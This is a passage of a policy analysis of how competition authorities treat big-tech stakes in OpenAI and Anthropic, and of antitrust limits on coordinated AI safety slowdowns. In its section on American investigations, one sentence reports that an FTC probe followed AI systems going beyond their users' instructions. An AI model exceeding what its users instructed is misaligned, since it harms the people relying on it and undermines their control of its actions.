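The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of those events. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but the staff revolt also mattered. Microsoft gave its views on the new board through Altman, but they were not decisive. Its earlier contracts had entitled it to appoint a director to the nonprofit, but it never used that right and no longer had it after 2023.

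Supplying OpenAI's computing gave Microsoft more leverage. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had any material influence. In September 2024 it told the CMA about levers Microsoft held over five critical inputs, most of which are redacted in the published text. Exclusivity had hampered OpenAI's sales and its work with companies that used other clouds. But on January 21, 2025, six weeks before the CMA's decision, Microsoft announced looser terms that let OpenAI get some of its computing elsewhere. The CMA gave this change particular weight and concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but not control.

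Admitting influence over OpenAI did not hurt Microsoft, because its influence dated from 2019, too long ago for the CMA to review, and even a high level of influence fell short of control. Amazon would find it awkward to use this defense, since it consistently told the CMA that it had no material influence over Anthropic.

The CMA also fully reviewed a much smaller deal, Microsoft's 2024 hiring of Inflection's staff. It treated the hiring as a merger, although Microsoft had invested far less in Inflection than in OpenAI, and cleared it.

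### Brussels and Bonn

The European Commission examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in the first half of 2024. In June, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control, so the merger rules did not apply. She added that the Commission would ask about the companies' exclusivity clauses under the rules against anticompetitive agreements and abuse of dominance, which don't require control. The Commission is not known to have opened a formal case.

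German law sets a lower threshold, covering any "competitively significant influence". Germany's competition authority said in November 2023 that Microsoft probably had this influence over OpenAI. But OpenAI had done too little business in Germany when Microsoft gained that influence, so the deal wasn't subject to review there either. A lower threshold for influence doesn't help much if the authority can only review deals involving startups that already have large local sales.

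### The American investigations

The FTC released its staff report on the partnerships in January 2025, shortly before the report's most prominent critic, Andrew Ferguson, took over the agency. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that he voted to publish the report because Congress and the public deserved to know how the deals worked. However, he called its section on possible harm to competition speculation. He thought a study of only three partnerships, finished within a year, was too limited to support broad conclusions. He wrote that readers should skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

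Ferguson still wanted the FTC to make sure that big technology companies did not control AI developers in order to blunt a competitive threat. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) predicted closer scrutiny of the sector under the new majority. The FTC has not announced a case against any of the stakes since then.

The FTC's open investigation of Microsoft began in 2024 and concerns licensing terms that may keep customers from moving to other clouds. By February 2026 the agency had sent demands for information to at least half a dozen competitors, including questions about how Microsoft bundles AI and security software with its other products, according to Sophia's *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices, questions rivals*. No complaint, settlement or closure has been reported since. A case could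 restrict how Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models, but the reported questions don't concern its shares in OpenAI.

The FTC also confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The inquiry concerns risks to consumers, not the partnerships, and came after AI systems had gone beyond their users' instructions (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). It also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*).

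### Making companies report minority deals

If notification had been compulsory, the CMA would have seen Google's side letter about 18 months earlier. Notification alone would not have been enough, because the CMA received Microsoft's note in 2023 and chose not to act.

In 2014 the European Commission proposed requiring companies to report a stake of about 20% or more in a competitor, supplier or customer, and a stake of 5% or more if it came with something like a board seat or access to sensitive information. It later dropped the idea as out of proportion to the problem. The rule would probably cover Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. It would miss Nvidia's stake of about 3.5% in OpenAI and nearly all the telecom operators' stakes, which seems about right.

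The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can already review a foreign company's non-controlling stake in certain technology businesses if the investor gets a board or observer seat, confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. The rule doesn't apply to Amazon and Google because they are American, but Congress could adapt it to cover American investors.

Notification would barely hinder safety research. The usual American waiting period is 30 days, which a developer could plan for. Notification could burden a corporate fund that makes dozens of small investments, unless the law exempted small deals.

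### Limiting exclusivity

The CMA's evidence on OpenAI is the best argument for a ban. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration never went ahead.

A ban on exclusive cloud contracts would change little for OpenAI or Anthropic now, because OpenAI has been allowed to sell through any cloud provider since April 2026 and Anthropic's main contracts were never exclusive. It would matter to the next young developer, but it could also reduce early investment. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 partly to keep it from moving to Amazon, and might have offered much less if OpenAI had been free to leave. Less money would have meant less research of every kind, including safety research. Limiting exclusivity to two or three years would preserve most of the reason to invest early.

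A ban on exclusive cloud contracts would still allow minimum spending commitments, which can restrict a developer almost as much. Anthropic's commitments restrict it this way even though it has more than one cloud supplier.

### Separating clouds from models

Separating cloud providers from model developers would deal with the conflict of interest more thoroughly than any other remedy, because a cloud provider that doesn't build models has none of its own to favor and no reason to use what it learns from a partner to compete with that partner. Separation would also force Google to part with either Google DeepMind or the data centers where DeepMind trains its models.

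An independent Google DeepMind would lose the Alphabet profits that now pay for its research, including its safety research. It would need outside money and an enormous computing contract, and Google would be the obvious source of both. Without limits on minority stakes, separation could therefore leave Google and DeepMind with a relationship like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI.

American courts rarely break up companies, and only after finding that they broke the law. Britain can take the milder step of regulating how a powerful company behaves. In October 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the CMA set rules for the company. The CMA would then look at whether other AI providers can compete fairly with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, according to the Society for Computers & Law's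 *CMA consults on designating Microsoft with SMS under DMCC Act*. The final decision is due by February 2027. Microsoft disputes the CMA's view and says customers can use its products alongside competing ones, according to The Indian Express's *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*.

The CMA has not proposed this status for cloud services, where it has relied on voluntary changes by Amazon and Microsoft. Both have begun connecting their data centers to rivals' and have dropped the fee for moving data to another provider. These changes make it cheaper for a developer to switch providers, even if its current provider owns a stake in it.

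### Making investors sell

Sharma bases the case for unwinding the stakes partly on the 2023 US merger guidelines, which cover minority holdings that give an investor influence, inside information or less reason to compete. There is a precedent from 1957, when the Supreme Court found that the chemical company du Pont had broken the Clayton Act with its 23% stake in General Motors, which bought du Pont's paints and fabrics. Du Pont eventually had to sell the shares, although it had acquired them some thirty years before the government sued. American law therefore has no equivalent of the CMA's four-month limit.

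A case against Amazon or Google would be harder to win than the one against du Pont, because du Pont's shares had votes and theirs do not. But the advice rights and computing contracts that came with the money would make it difficult for the two companies to argue that they hold their shares solely as an investment.

Sharma also cites the ban on one person serving as a director or officer of two competitors. The ban now has little to apply to, since Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in 2024 and Amazon has no seat at Anthropic.

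A forced sale would remove Google's financial interest in Anthropic's success and Amazon's reason, as a shareholder, to favor Anthropic, but it would leave the computing contracts and sales commissions in place. Amazon's shares and notes together represent about 3.48 billion Anthropic shares, more than three times the number sold in the whole November listing, so selling them would either take years or depress the price. Buyers would get voting shares, but the founders would keep their 50.1%.

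Anthropic would not have to return any money, because Amazon would be selling to other investors. It might lose the $15 billion that Amazon has yet to pay. If Anthropic then spent $15 billion less on computing for research, and safety work kept its 6% share, safety work would lose $900 million of computing. Anthropic could easily replace the money from its cash and its listing. OpenAI is more exposed, because the conditional $35 billion from Amazon is more than four times the cash it burned in 2025. A company that had to replace that much money quickly would probably not make protecting its safety budget its first priority.

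### Disclosure

Before Anthropic's listing, outsiders didn't know the ownership caps, the minimum payments or the link between Google's money and Anthropic's revenue. Outsiders still haven't read some of the terms that apply to OpenAI's investors and Anthropic's trust.

A disclosure rule could require developers above a certain size to publish any rights their investors have to advise them, see their models early or withhold funding. Publishing prices as well would be a mistake, because the three cloud providers could use them to avoid undercutting each other.

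Requiring disclosure of investment terms probably offers the most safety benefit for the burden it imposes. If the public could see that a developer would lose its next installment over a safety delay, the investor would be embarrassed to enforce the clause, and the developer could argue for an exception when it signed. Disclosure would not stop an investor from making threats privately.

### When competitors agree to slow down

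On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for an industry slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, publicly backed the call the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" and that this makes a subscription worth less.

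*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, but object to companies agreeing to do so. Anthropic's six-week delay in November would be legal under their theory. Their evidence of an agreement looks weak because the reported statements set no dates or limits, but the suit could still make lawyers nervous about the next meeting.

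Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said that companies need not wait for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson, who used the phrase "moat-digging", fears that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from newcomers.

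The antitrust risk depends on what the companies discuss. Since 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department have said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that reports of model weaknesses and misuse could get similar treatment, but that agreeing on release dates or the pace of development is much closer to a cartel's agreement to restrict output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent even a verified pause.

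A safety motive is a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and refused to weigh safety against competition. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case as a reason for agencies not to weigh the two for AI either. Most of the experts opposed an antitrust exemption and wanted official guidance, such as a Justice Department letter on whether the department would challenge a particular plan.

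Guidance would not have stopped the subscribers from suing, because it binds only the agency that issues it. A federal law on joint research gives only partial protection against private suits, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A statute requiring every developer to wait would be safest, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. The first step of Amodei's plan needs neither guidance nor a statute, because any company can invite outside evaluators on its own.

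Minority stakes make the antitrust problem worse. A parent and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one company, which can't conspire with itself, so Alphabet can set Google DeepMind's pace freely. A 13.7% stake in Anthropic gives Google no such protection. A plaintiff could even cite the stake in an antitrust suit, because Google gets back part of whatever Anthropic gains from a slowdown and already has a channel for advising Anthropic's managers. If the two companies want to exchange safety findings, they would be wise to separate the people who do so from those who handle the investment.

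An investor and a developer can more easily put safety terms in their own contract, since courts are usually more lenient toward agreements between a supplier and its customer than toward agreements between competitors. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board was one such arrangement. But all three cloud providers also compete with the developers they supply, so a clause that let one of them delay a rival's model would attract suspicion.

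### Do AI safety laws reach investors?

The main safety laws apply to whoever builds or sells a model. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report on each new model and to report serious incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that figure, but an affiliate is a company under the same control, so a minority investor's revenue normally isn't included. New York's similar law also applies to developers.

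The EU's AI Act places most duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but it also covers companies that build products on one. Microsoft therefore has duties for Copilot whether or not it owns shares in OpenAI.

Two large investors, Google and Nvidia, are among the six AI companies that signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models, set up an internal verification team, accept an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and its reported terms don't cover how signatories treat the developers they have invested in.

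An investor that pressed a developer to skip a safety test would therefore not break any of these laws. The developer could break California's law by skipping the test, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own published framework.
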